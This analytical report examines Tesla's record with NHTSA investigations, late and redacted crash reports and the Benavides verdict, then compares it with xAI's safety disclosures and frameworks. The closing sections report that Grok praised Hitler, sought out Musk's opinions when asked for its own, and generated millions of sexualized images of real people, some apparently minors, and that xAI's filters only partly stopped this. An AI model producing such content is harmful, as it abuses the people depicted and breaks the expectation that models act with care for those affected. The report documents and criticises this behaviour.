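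Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy." The design of the single-pull setting supports that criticism better than the crash counts do. A recall query alone doesn't prove that a remedy was bad. Three of the ten newest investigations NHTSA listed in early December 2026 were recall queries, including one about a fix for frozen rear-view cameras in Ford pickups.

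Most of Tesla's response to the query is not public. Tesla submitted its first answers on July 1, 2024, and requested confidential treatment for all of them, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). NHTSA extended the deadline for the remaining answers to August 28 so that Tesla could meet the requirements of the agency's new upload system. NHTSA has apparently not closed the query, which by December 2026 had been open for more than 31 months. The agency often runs late, so the delay doesn't show whether it thinks the remedy worked.

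### Traffic violations under Full Self-Driving

The recall query leaves out Full Self-Driving, which NHTSA is examining separately. In October 2025 it opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. No deaths were reported. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) describes two main problems. Cars drove through red lights, some after stopping completely, and they moved into lanes meant for oncoming traffic. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem.

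In the Autopilot investigation, the main problem was drivers who had stopped watching. Here the agency is asking whether the software can act so suddenly that even an attentive driver has no time to respond. If a car stops at a red light and then pulls out into cross traffic, the driver may have a second or less to notice and brake, so telling drivers to stay alert would be a poor remedy.

NHTSA sent Tesla a detailed request for information in December 2025. The agency's traffic-violation investigation was still active in April 2026, after a series of meetings with Tesla, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). By then, NHTSA had upgraded a separate investigation, into how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility, to an engineering analysis. NHTSA has apparently neither upgraded nor closed the traffic-violation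 case, so there is no official finding of a defect.

### Investigations that ended without a recall

Other investigations have gone better for Tesla. In January 2025 NHTSA began examining Actually Smart Summon, which lets an owner move a parked car with a phone app. The agency found 97 crashes, mostly minor bumps against gates, posts and parked cars, and no injuries. Tesla released its first two updates nine days after the investigation opened and four more by November. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) records that the agency closed the case on April 3, 2026, because incidents were rare and minor.

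The investigation of unexpected braking took much longer. Drivers reported that their cars suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 miles an hour on the highway with nothing ahead. NHTSA opened the case in February 2022 and eventually counted reports from about 25,900 of the 695,000 vehicles covered, but found no collisions. Tesla released two updates within about six weeks of the case opening. Reports to the agency fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) notes that complaints had risen along with publicity about the problem, so fading news coverage may explain part of the fall. The agency closed the case on June 29, 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

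In both cases, NHTSA said that closing the investigation did not rule out a safety defect and that it could act again. Even so, these results count in Tesla's favor, particularly in the braking case, where complaints stayed low for years after the updates.

Some accusations against Tesla have also proved weak. After a Tesla crashed into a Texas home in June 2026 and killed a woman inside, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press (*Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026). In December, NHTSA rejected a petition that blamed sudden acceleration on an electronic flaw in about 2.2 million Teslas. The agency found nothing to show that such a flaw had caused the incidents it reviewed (Lee-Jones, *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*, 2026). Counting every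 complaint and petition would therefore make Tesla's record look worse than it is.

### The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of false advertising, alleging that it had misled customers into believing its cars could drive themselves. Tesla replied that the state had implicitly approved the Autopilot name by not objecting to it for years, according to Storyfa's *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be*. This argument addresses whether the regulator treated Tesla fairly, but it does not show that customers understood what the cars could do.

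In December 2025 a California administrative judge ruled that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was deceptive and proposed suspending the company's licenses to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the ruling but put the manufacturing suspension on hold, and gave Tesla 60 days to correct its marketing before any suspension of sales. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. It stopped using the name Autopilot in its California marketing, and the department dropped the threatened suspension in February 2026. Tesla also went to court to overturn the finding that its marketing was deceptive.

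NHTSA had independently reached a similar view of the name. In its crash analysis, the agency wrote that "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control, while other companies mostly use words such as "assist." According to Transport Topics, an NHTSA official told Tesla in May 2024, five months after the recall, that seven posts on X conflicted with the company's stated message that drivers must stay in control. The posts showed disengaged drivers using Full Self-Driving.

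Tesla's claims about its cars' future abilities have also proved wrong. Many customers paid thousands of dollars for cars that were supposed to eventually drive themselves. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Musk acknowledged that millions of cars built between early 2019 and early 2023 lacked the computers and cameras to drive without supervision, and outlined ways to compensate their owners. The admission was candid, but it came years after Tesla sold the cars.

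The company's safety statistics are harder to judge. Tesla usually counts crashes in which an air bag or similar device deployed, and NHTSA found that air bags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. Comparing Tesla's figures with all police-reported crashes would therefore make its cars look safer than they are. In a 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office questioned a newer claim of "85% less crashes," which relied on a method that Tesla had revised.

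### Speed, remedy and public claims

Tesla can partly defend how long it took to act. NHTSA closed an earlier Autopilot investigation, opened in 2016, without identifying a defect trend, so for some years the company could reasonably say that its regulator had found nothing to recall. But by the time that case closed, Tesla had already begun switching Autopilot off for the rest of a drive if the driver ignored warnings, so it knew that some drivers stopped paying attention and that warnings might need to carry a penalty. It didn't introduce the week-long suspension until the recall, more than two years into the second investigation and after NHTSA had pressed for action. Tesla changed Summon much more quickly, but those fixes improved the product with no downside for users. The Autopilot remedy had to make the product less convenient, as many safeguards on frontier models do.

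The remedy's effect on crashes is unknown, at least outside Tesla and NHTSA. Part of its design was weak because it relied on drivers to turn on a protection they might not know they needed. Fatal crashes have continued. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more in November, but a report that the software was engaged does not establish that it caused the crash.

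The strongest evidence against Tesla concerns its public claims. The California judge and NHTSA both objected to what the company told customers, and Musk has conceded that many of the cars cannot do what buyers paid for. Tesla did warn drivers to stay attentive throughout, but the names and images it used to promote the system made the warning easier to ignore.

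## Tesla's crash data: late reports, redactions and a jury verdict

When a Tesla crashes, its computer normally sends the camera video and sensor readings to the company. Investigators, victims and the public then depend largely on Tesla to learn what the software was doing, much as outsiders depend on frontier labs for evidence about the labs' models.

### Crashes reported months late

In August 2025 NHTSA opened AQ25002, the audit query into Tesla's delayed crash reports. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and told the agency it had fixed the problem, according to Claims Journal.

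The deadline for reporting a crash runs from the day the company receives notice of it, so a report that arrives months after the crash may still comply with the rules. If a collision destroys a car's modem and nobody contacts Tesla, the company may not know about the crash for a long time. But if an employee read about the crash in the news the next morning, the company had notice that day, and a report filed months later is late.

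In its October 2025 letter, NHTSA listed more than 100 reports and asked Tesla when and how it had learned of each crash. In some reports, Tesla gave the source as an "Internal Data Process Review." In others, it named an employee's verbal notification, an emailed request for data, or the National Transportation Safety Board, another federal agency, which investigates accidents. Tesla's automatic monitoring had presumably missed the crashes that the company learned about from the board.

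Part of the letter supports Tesla's explanation. NHTSA understood that Tesla had found gaps in its crash data sources and had begun searching older data for crashes it should have reported. If most of the late reports came from that search, Tesla's own effort to correct the failure brought it to light. NHTSA also asked for Tesla's assessments of car components that may have failed to transmit data. These assessments and the record of system outages would help confirm or refute the company's account.

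NHTSA asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. A data fault cannot easily explain this omission, because Tesla evidently knew about the crash. According to a news headline that the agency cited, the company had blamed it on a drunk driver. The agency also asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits whose allegations Tesla's data do not support. If the company leaves such crashes out of its reports, it is applying its own test, because the Standing General Order also covers unverified crashes.

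NHTSA asked Tesla for answers by November 21, 2025. If a broken data system explains nearly all the delays, Tesla's failing was more about competence than honesty. That would be only partly reassuring to anyone predicting how a frontier lab will behave, because a developer that can't find its own incidents can't report them on time.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

On November 28, 2023, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving had a fatal crash in poor visibility. Tesla reported it seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began developing a fix the next day, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

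Full Self-Driving relies on cameras alone. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar, which detects objects by their radio echoes and so isn't affected by sun glare. Glare, fog and dust can all obscure a camera's view, and Tesla added software that is supposed to detect a degraded view and warn the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after reports of four crashes, and the number later rose to nine. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no warning until immediately before impact.

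The assessment of Tesla's response depends on when the company learned of the fatal crash, and NHTSA's summary does not include the date it received notice. If Tesla found out in the last week of June 2024, it started work on a fix almost immediately. If it had known since the winter, both the report and the fix came months late, and other drivers kept using the unimproved software in the meantime.

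The fix was partial at best. Tesla itself concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, and the warning would not necessarily have prevented those three. NHTSA also found more crashes in similar conditions when it reviewed Tesla's answers.

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labeling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. A search for crashes involving Full Self-Driving will miss some if they aren't reliably labeled. One of the nine crashes is also on the list of possibly late reports in NHTSA's audit query.

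In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The agency sent Tesla 24 more requests on July 2 in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due on August 12.

Several of these requests bear on whether Tesla knew more about the weakness than it told drivers. NHTSA asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us," which it considered particularly relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. It also asked for the emails, meeting notes and test records behind the document. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it is weak evidence of what the company concluded. Tesla did hand over the document, though in response to a compulsory request.

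NHTSA also asked why Tesla had made a warning less noticeable. In 2024 the company changed the color of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often.

In a related request, NHTSA asked about changes since April 2023 that reduced false detections of poor visibility, which can make a car brake or slow down unnecessarily. Raising the threshold at which a detector reacts reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more real hazards. Tesla was dealing with complaints about unexpected braking during the same period, which may have pushed it toward a higher threshold. NHTSA asked for counts of correct, false and missed detections, which would show whether the changes led to more misses.

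The agency then listed 15 public statements about Full Self-Driving and asked Tesla whether each was accurate. In one, Musk wrote on X that the system "can operate in all conditions," in reply to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla's account said the system could drive in whiteout conditions. Tesla had also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA asked how the technique worked, which cars had it and what the tests had found.

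Tesla will have difficulty defending these statements if its engineers were documenting crashes in glare and fog while the company was making them. But NHTSA had only asked about the statements, and an engineering analysis is not a finding of a defect. The agency also asked Tesla whether, for each relevant software change, it intended to file a recall and, if not, why not. The request concerns a habit NHTSA had questioned after the 2023 recall, when Tesla released some safety fixes as ordinary updates.

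### Redacted crash reports

Tesla asks NHTSA to withhold the most useful parts of its crash reports as confidential business information, as the Standing General Order allows. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) found that virtually all of Tesla's driver-assistance reports lacked the software version, the field on whether the car was within its approved operating area, and the narrative, which was missing from 99.9 percent. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted essentially none of theirs. Lambert edits Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site that is often harshly critical of Tesla, but anyone can check the redactions in the public data.

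Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of all driver-assistance crash reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes. Lambert concedes that this number isn't necessarily a problem, because Tesla's systems probably cover more miles than any other company's. But Tesla's large share means its policy keeps most of the industry's crash narratives from the public.

Tesla leaves a few fields visible, including the city, month, vehicle, type of road, speed and time. Lambert has used them to match reports with fatal crashes that local news outlets had covered as ordinary accidents. Matching can show that a driver-assistance system was on when the car crashed or shortly before, but not what the system did.

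Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a March letter about data on eight crashes, argues that publication would cause the company substantial competitive harm by revealing what its software can do, what data its cars record and transmit, and how it investigates incidents. This is somewhat convincing for detailed engineering data, which a rival could study. It is much less convincing for software version numbers, which Tesla already publishes in its release notes. If the crash reports included them, outsiders could compare crashes before and after an update, which would be one of the few public ways to check whether a remedy had worked.

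NHTSA sees the complete reports, and its chief counsel rules on confidentiality claims, so the agency shares responsibility for what the public cannot read. Even so, the redactions are better evidence of Tesla's attitude to disclosure than the late reports, because the redactions are clearly deliberate.

Tesla also withheld the narratives of its robotaxi crashes, which it reports separately as crashes of an automated driving system. Waymo's reports gave more detail. In May 2026, 17 of Tesla's robotaxi narratives became public. But in June two US senators were still asking NHTSA why it allowed Tesla to redact its crash details, and in September Lambert found that the driver-assistance narratives were still missing.

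### The dispute over safety statistics

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal spent most of their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) on Tesla's safety statistics. After Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, its chief financial officer reportedly claimed that a car using Full Self-Driving was "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and the chair of the board repeated the claim to shareholders. The senators draw on a Reuters investigation to argue that Tesla's methods exaggerate the software's advantage.

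The most serious objection is that Tesla compared air-bag crashes of its own cars with federal figures for tow-away crashes, a broader category that includes many milder ones.

Suppose that cars using Full Self-Driving crash exactly as often as other cars, and that an air bag deploys in 50 of every 100 tow-away crashes. Tesla's method would count only the 50 air-bag crashes for its own cars but all 100 tow-away crashes for the others, so the software would appear to halve the risk even though it made no difference. The 50 is invented, but any number below 100 would favor Tesla. The senators point out that federal data on air-bag crashes exist, so Tesla could have compared air-bag crashes in both groups.

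Tesla also compared its cars with the average vehicle on US roads, which is much older than the average Tesla. Newer cars from many manufacturers have safety features that make crashes rarer and less severe, so some of the apparent benefit of Full Self-Driving may come from the cars being newer. Comparing the software with human drivers in similar Teslas on similar roads would remove much of this problem.

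Another objection is that Tesla counts a crash as a Full Self-Driving crash only if the software was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, whereas the Standing General Order uses 30 seconds. For example, the software might steer toward a barrier, and the driver might grab the wheel, swerve and hit another vehicle eight seconds later. Tesla would have to report that crash to NHTSA if it were serious enough, but could leave it out of its Full Self-Driving statistics.

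A short window can be an honest choice. At 60 miles an hour, a car covers half a mile in 30 seconds, and a driver who has been in control for that long may well be to blame for the crash. NHTSA used a 15-second window in its July 2026 questions about poor visibility. Many dangerous takeovers probably end in a crash or a recovery within a few seconds, so the choice of window may distort Tesla's figures less than the air-bag comparison does. Tesla could show how much the window matters by publishing its results for both.

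The senators' remaining objection is that severe crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor cellular connections and damage to a car's communication systems may affect which events it captures. Tesla deserves credit for disclosing this, but the disclosure does little to correct a headline claim of "10x safer." If the missing crashes are disproportionately severe, the published rates will look better than they should, and nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

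None of this shows that Full Self-Driving is more dangerous than a human driver. It could be safer, but Tesla's figures do not give a reliable estimate of the difference. The Office of Senator Markey also blames NHTSA for not collecting mileage under the Standing General Order and for not requiring independent checks of companies' public safety claims. But in its investigation of poor visibility, the agency has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024 in each driving mode. Those figures would let NHTSA calculate some crash rates itself, even if the public never sees them.

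### The missing file in Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo suffered severe injuries. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). These victims had not chosen to use the system and had no chance to read its warnings.

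Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. The dispute over evidence centered on what Tesla calls a snapshot, the package of data a car's computer assembles after a crash. Tesla can use a snapshot to make an augmented video showing what the car detected and what the software commanded it to do. The plaintiffs said other log data would show that the car's radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, which at 62 miles an hour is almost four seconds before impact.

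The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla produced some logs and video from the forward-facing camera, but said it could not find a snapshot and had concluded that the car never sent one. In May 2024 it told the court that it had no log data beyond what it had already produced.

That August the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted that it had the data from the beginning, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025).

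Tesla said this was an honest mistake. Its staff had searched for the snapshot using the identifiers for the car's computer and for the trip, and found nothing with either. Tesla called its failure reasonable or, at worst, a negligent oversight, and offered to pay the costs it had caused.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of a long deception. They alleged that it talked a police investigator out of requesting the data, that someone at the company tried to delete the snapshot from its servers, and that Tesla later tried to overwrite the copy in the car. They asked the judge to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot's defect as proved. Electrek (2025), drawing on the trial transcript, also accuses Tesla of deception and reports that the car uploaded the file within about three minutes of the crash.

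Judge Beth Bloom ruled on the dispute in April 2025, three months before the trial. She was "not persuaded that Tesla willfully withheld information" or deliberately tried to destroy evidence, but she found a "negligent failure" to locate and produce it and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' related legal and expert costs. Her finding on intent counts in Tesla's favor, since she had reviewed the depositions and both sides' arguments. It doesn't fully exonerate Tesla, because the plaintiffs were asking for a default judgment, which requires very strong proof of bad faith. Bloom also noted that the plaintiffs now had all the evidence and enough time to use it.

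Tesla has now blamed its own record-keeping for missing crash data at least three times: in this lawsuit, in the audit query and in the visibility investigation. Each explanation may be true. These cases are also a somewhat biased sample, because an error that made Tesla hand over too much data would never have led to a dispute. But poor records have repeatedly delayed or reduced what outsiders learned about Tesla's crashes, and the company has less excuse for the next failure after having this problem several times.

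Another Florida judge took a harsher view of Tesla in October 2025. The judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations in a lawsuit over a 2021 crash that killed Nicholas Garcia and Jazmin Alcala, according to Electrek's *Judge sanctions Tesla for 'willful' and 'deliberate' violations in fatal crash lawsuit*. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that Tesla repeatedly failed to produce documents about vehicle testing, then supplied them in a format that made them nearly useless to the plaintiffs.

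The families in that case blamed a vehicle defect or a faulty repair. Garcia had earlier taken the car to Tesla with steering and suspension trouble. The lawsuit therefore provides little evidence about driver assistance, but it provides stronger evidence of deliberate withholding than anything Bloom found. Electrek's later report on the *Benavides* appeal wrongly attributes the October finding to Bloom's case.

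### The verdict and the appeal

In July 2025, the jury heard only the claims that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of the danger. Bloom had already ruled for Tesla on the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, according to the *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine* from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. At trial, Tesla blamed McGee and argued that no driver-assistance system of this kind could have prevented the crash.

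In August the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at about $129 million. Tesla owed about $43 million of that, plus $200 million in punitive damages awarded against it alone, for a total of $243 million. McGee had settled separately. Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). The refusal is weak evidence about Tesla's candor, since a company that believes it is not at fault may also prefer a trial.

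The verdict establishes very little about concealment. The jury did not have to decide whether Tesla had hidden the snapshot, because that has no bearing on whether the car's design was defective. Jurors heard evidence about the missing data, which may have influenced the punitive award, but the verdict does not show how they arrived at the amount. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the judge should not have admitted this evidence and that it had prejudiced the jury. If Tesla is right, part of the $200 million reflects the jurors' anger about the data, but that would not mean they found that Tesla had acted deliberately.

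Bloom's April order is better evidence on that point because she addressed it directly and gave reasons. But she wrote it before the trial, so the jurors may have heard testimony she had not considered. The verdict is more informative about Tesla's design and warnings. Jurors knew that McGee had been looking for his phone and still assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla.

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

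Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, arguing that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, opposes any legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

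Much of Tesla's appeal is about money. The company argues that Florida law allows no punitive damages in this case, or at most three times the compensation it owes. Tesla puts that compensation at $42.3 million, so the cap would reduce the punitive award from $200 million to about $127 million. Even a complete victory on appeal would not change Tesla's concession that it had the snapshot throughout the years when the plaintiffs were trying to get it.

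## From Tesla to xAI: a shared leader and a different company

xAI is not Tesla. It develops language models, its engineers are different, and car safety law doesn't apply to Grok. The two companies share Elon Musk, so comparing them tests whether a pattern of conduct follows a leader from one company to another.

Musk is chief executive of both Tesla and xAI's parent, SpaceX, and controls the election of SpaceX's directors, according to an amended prospectus (*S-1/A*) that SpaceX filed in 2026 before selling shares to the public. Tesla and SpaceX also collaborate on projects such as Terafab, a planned chip factory. But Musk divides his time among several businesses, so any pattern in how Tesla handles defects would have to spread to xAI through decisions he makes himself or people he appoints. Research on repeat violations provides only weak evidence that this happens. One study found that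 antitrust offending fell after a company replaced its chief executive, but it did not track how the executives behaved in their next jobs.

Musk's stated views on AI are also a reason to expect xAI to behave better than Tesla. He has publicly called AI an existential threat since 2014 and has campaigned for stricter regulation, as Nolan noted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). Someone who believes AI is that dangerous might take more care with a frontier model than with a car.

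If conduct does follow the leader, Tesla's record suggests these answers to the five questions:

| Question | What Tesla's record suggests about xAI |
|---|---|
| How soon did the company act? | Quickly if a fix costs little, slowly if it makes the product less appealing |
| What did it disclose unforced? | Little beyond what the law requires |
| Did the remedy work? | Only partly, with some of the burden left to users |
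| Were its public claims accurate? | Often too favorable, especially Musk's own |
| How did it treat regulators, courts and critics? | It disputes their findings and blames misuse |

### Grok 4 and the missing model card

In July 2023 several leading developers promised the White House that they would publish safety reports with their most powerful new models. xAI, then four months old, did not join them. In May 2024 it signed the Seoul commitments, promising to publish a safety framework and be open about risk assessments. xAI released a draft framework in February 2025 but missed its own May deadline for the finished policy.

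Two months later, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. According to Nolan, the company had published no safety tests for earlier Grok models either, and it did not answer questions about whether a card for Grok 4 existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had run evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

If Hendrycks was right, xAI ran tests but did not disclose them, which is less serious than not running them. But outsiders could not judge whether the tests were any good or whether the results called for stronger safeguards. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, made this objection and called the release "reckless." Marks works for a competitor, but his objection is sound. Google and OpenAI had also released models before their model cards were ready, though xAI's failure was more extreme.

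xAI was much more open about Grok's behavior. That same month an earlier version of the chatbot had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler," and xAI apologized. It then found two related faults in Grok 4. Asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and picked up the MechaHitler meme. Asked what it thought about a subject, it looked for what Musk or xAI had said. The company explained both faults publicly, changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message) and posted the changes on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

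Tesla's record gave little reason to expect that xAI would publish Grok's prompt. Outsiders could read what xAI had changed and test whether Grok behaved differently, whereas Tesla withholds even the software version from its public crash reports. But publishing a prompt is easy, and the faults were already public. xAI did not publish test results on biological weapons, which could have embarrassed it in a new way or forced it to delay a release.

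xAI now says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes detailed model cards for each of its frontier models. The statement sets no deadline, so a card published a month after the model would satisfy it. California's SB 53 now requires a report before release, so publishing a model card on time is weaker evidence of candor than it would have been for Grok 4.

### Two frameworks, six months apart

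xAI dated one version of its framework December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and declared in it that the document complied with the California law. The next version took effect on June 30, 2026, about a month before the European Commission could begin fining developers of general-purpose models, and it borrows its terms from the EU's Code of Practice. The timing suggests that the law had a good deal to do with both revisions.

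| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Malicious use; loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Named tests | Several, including tests of virology, hacking and honesty | None |
| Conditions for release | Two numerical limits, with room to weigh benefits against risks | Risks must be "acceptable," with no published figure |
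| Thieves the security should stop | Motivated non-state actors | Non-state actors, insiders and state-sponsored groups |

In the December version, xAI (2025) set two limits. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on a biology and chemistry test that the company developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. Its rate of dishonesty also had to be below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

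The honesty limit is very lax, since a model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would pass. The biology limit is stricter, but it applies to each question separately, and a determined user can keep asking. If each restricted request had an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who made 20 would have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and one answer may be of little use, so the calculation only shows why a low rate per question can still leave a substantial risk.

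These limits were weak, but outsiders could use them. A researcher could run MASK on a new Grok model and compare the result with the company's promise. The June version has no such figures. xAI (2026) says it reviews "risk tiers" for each kind of risk and considers whether a model has reached a threshold, but it publishes neither the tiers nor the thresholds. It may keep them in internal documents, but unless it publishes them, only xAI can say whether a release broke the framework. Because a vague policy is harder to violate, this matters more now that California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own policy.

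In other respects the June version is stronger. xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and says it may run smaller evaluations after a serious incident or the release of an updated model. It also says it will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. In December it said the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks a particular test revealed.

The two versions also differ on hacking. In December, xAI cited independent assessments in which its models performed below human professionals, and it relied on training and instructing the models to refuse harmful requests. By June, it acknowledged that frontier models working as agents could already give attackers meaningful help, and it listed moderation filters and monitoring among its defenses. This is a candid change of position, though the statement is about frontier models in general, not Grok specifically.

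Tesla's record would suggest that xAI's policy will look respectable but be hard for outsiders to check. The June version partly fits this description. But a company that cared only about appearances would not have needed to publish numerical limits in December, and xAI's lawyers may have removed them simply because precise promises create liability.

### The flood of sexualized images

Grok's image tools soon put xAI to a much more public test. Virginia says the company gave all Grok users image generation and editing in December 2025. Users of X, the social media platform xAI had bought earlier, could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress them. Satter, Wang and Dastin (2026) of Reuters reported that the results included images of women, and sometimes minors, in revealing bikinis or underwear or in degrading poses.

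The most widely cited estimate, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, is that Grok created and posted about 3 million sexualized images on X, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. This happened over eight days starting in late December, according to the lawsuits described in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Almost 30 percent of the images of children that the group found were still available on X a week or more after someone had flagged them.

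These figures are estimates, and "sexualized" covers more than nudity, so some of the 23,000 images may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, Grok would have posted about 2,300 sexualized images of apparent children in just over a week.

During the scandal, Musk put the number of nude pictures of minors that he knew Grok had produced at "literally zero." His statement could be true and still mislead, because much of the alarm was about images of children in underwear or bikinis. Tesla's air-bag statistics can mislead in a similar way.

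The episode also casts doubt on a claim in xAI's December framework. The company wrote that, as a safety measure, it monitored the public's interactions with Grok on X and responded rapidly to risks. It dated the document December 30, as the images were spreading. The framework mainly covers weapons and loss of control, so the images did not necessarily breach it. But they appeared publicly on a platform xAI owned, so they were far easier to detect than a user privately seeking help with a pathogen.

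A small safety team may help explain the failure. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle also examined X's three annual risk reports, which EU law requires. None assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item." Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or closely connected to it. The European Commission is still investigating whether X broke the law.

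### What the restrictions achieved

xAI acted very fast by the standards of the Autopilot recall. After Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January, xAI stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. That month it also said it had added measures to block requests for sexualized images of real people, and that it prevented users from creating them where that is illegal.

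The pressure was also much greater than anything Tesla had faced over Autopilot. Two countries had announced bans, others were opening investigations, and US lawmakers wanted Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores. A filter is also quicker to change than a system that monitors drivers. The speed therefore shows that xAI can act within weeks when it risks losing access to its customers, but it is weaker evidence of what xAI would do after a worrying internal test that nobody else had seen.

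The first restriction was an odd remedy, because it left the same tool available to anyone who paid. Virginia alleges that it "simply made that generation profitable." A more charitable explanation is that a subscription links an account to payment details, which might deter some abuse and help the police. The change probably also reduced the number of images, since many users would not pay, but it did nothing for the victims of users who paid.

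The later measures were also incomplete. In February, Reuters reported that Grok still made sexualized images even when users warned it that the people shown had not consented. In April, NBC News found that Grok was still publicly generating such images of actors and pop stars. Satter and colleagues concluded that the measures appeared to have slowed the abusive material but not stopped it.

A WIRED investigation in June found sexualized deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI removed the links WIRED had found. The finding concerned images the platform hosted, some of which may have been old, but a company with working safeguards should not have needed journalists to find them. If xAI removed only those links, it acted like the manufacturers that fixed their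 violation of the clause an inspector had cited while breaking others.

Reporters who get a few images past a safeguard can prove that it sometimes fails, but they cannot measure how often it works. xAI could publish the number of requests it blocks and estimate how many harmful ones it misses. Like Tesla with its recall, xAI holds the data needed to measure how much its remedy has helped.

### The lawsuits and xAI's reply

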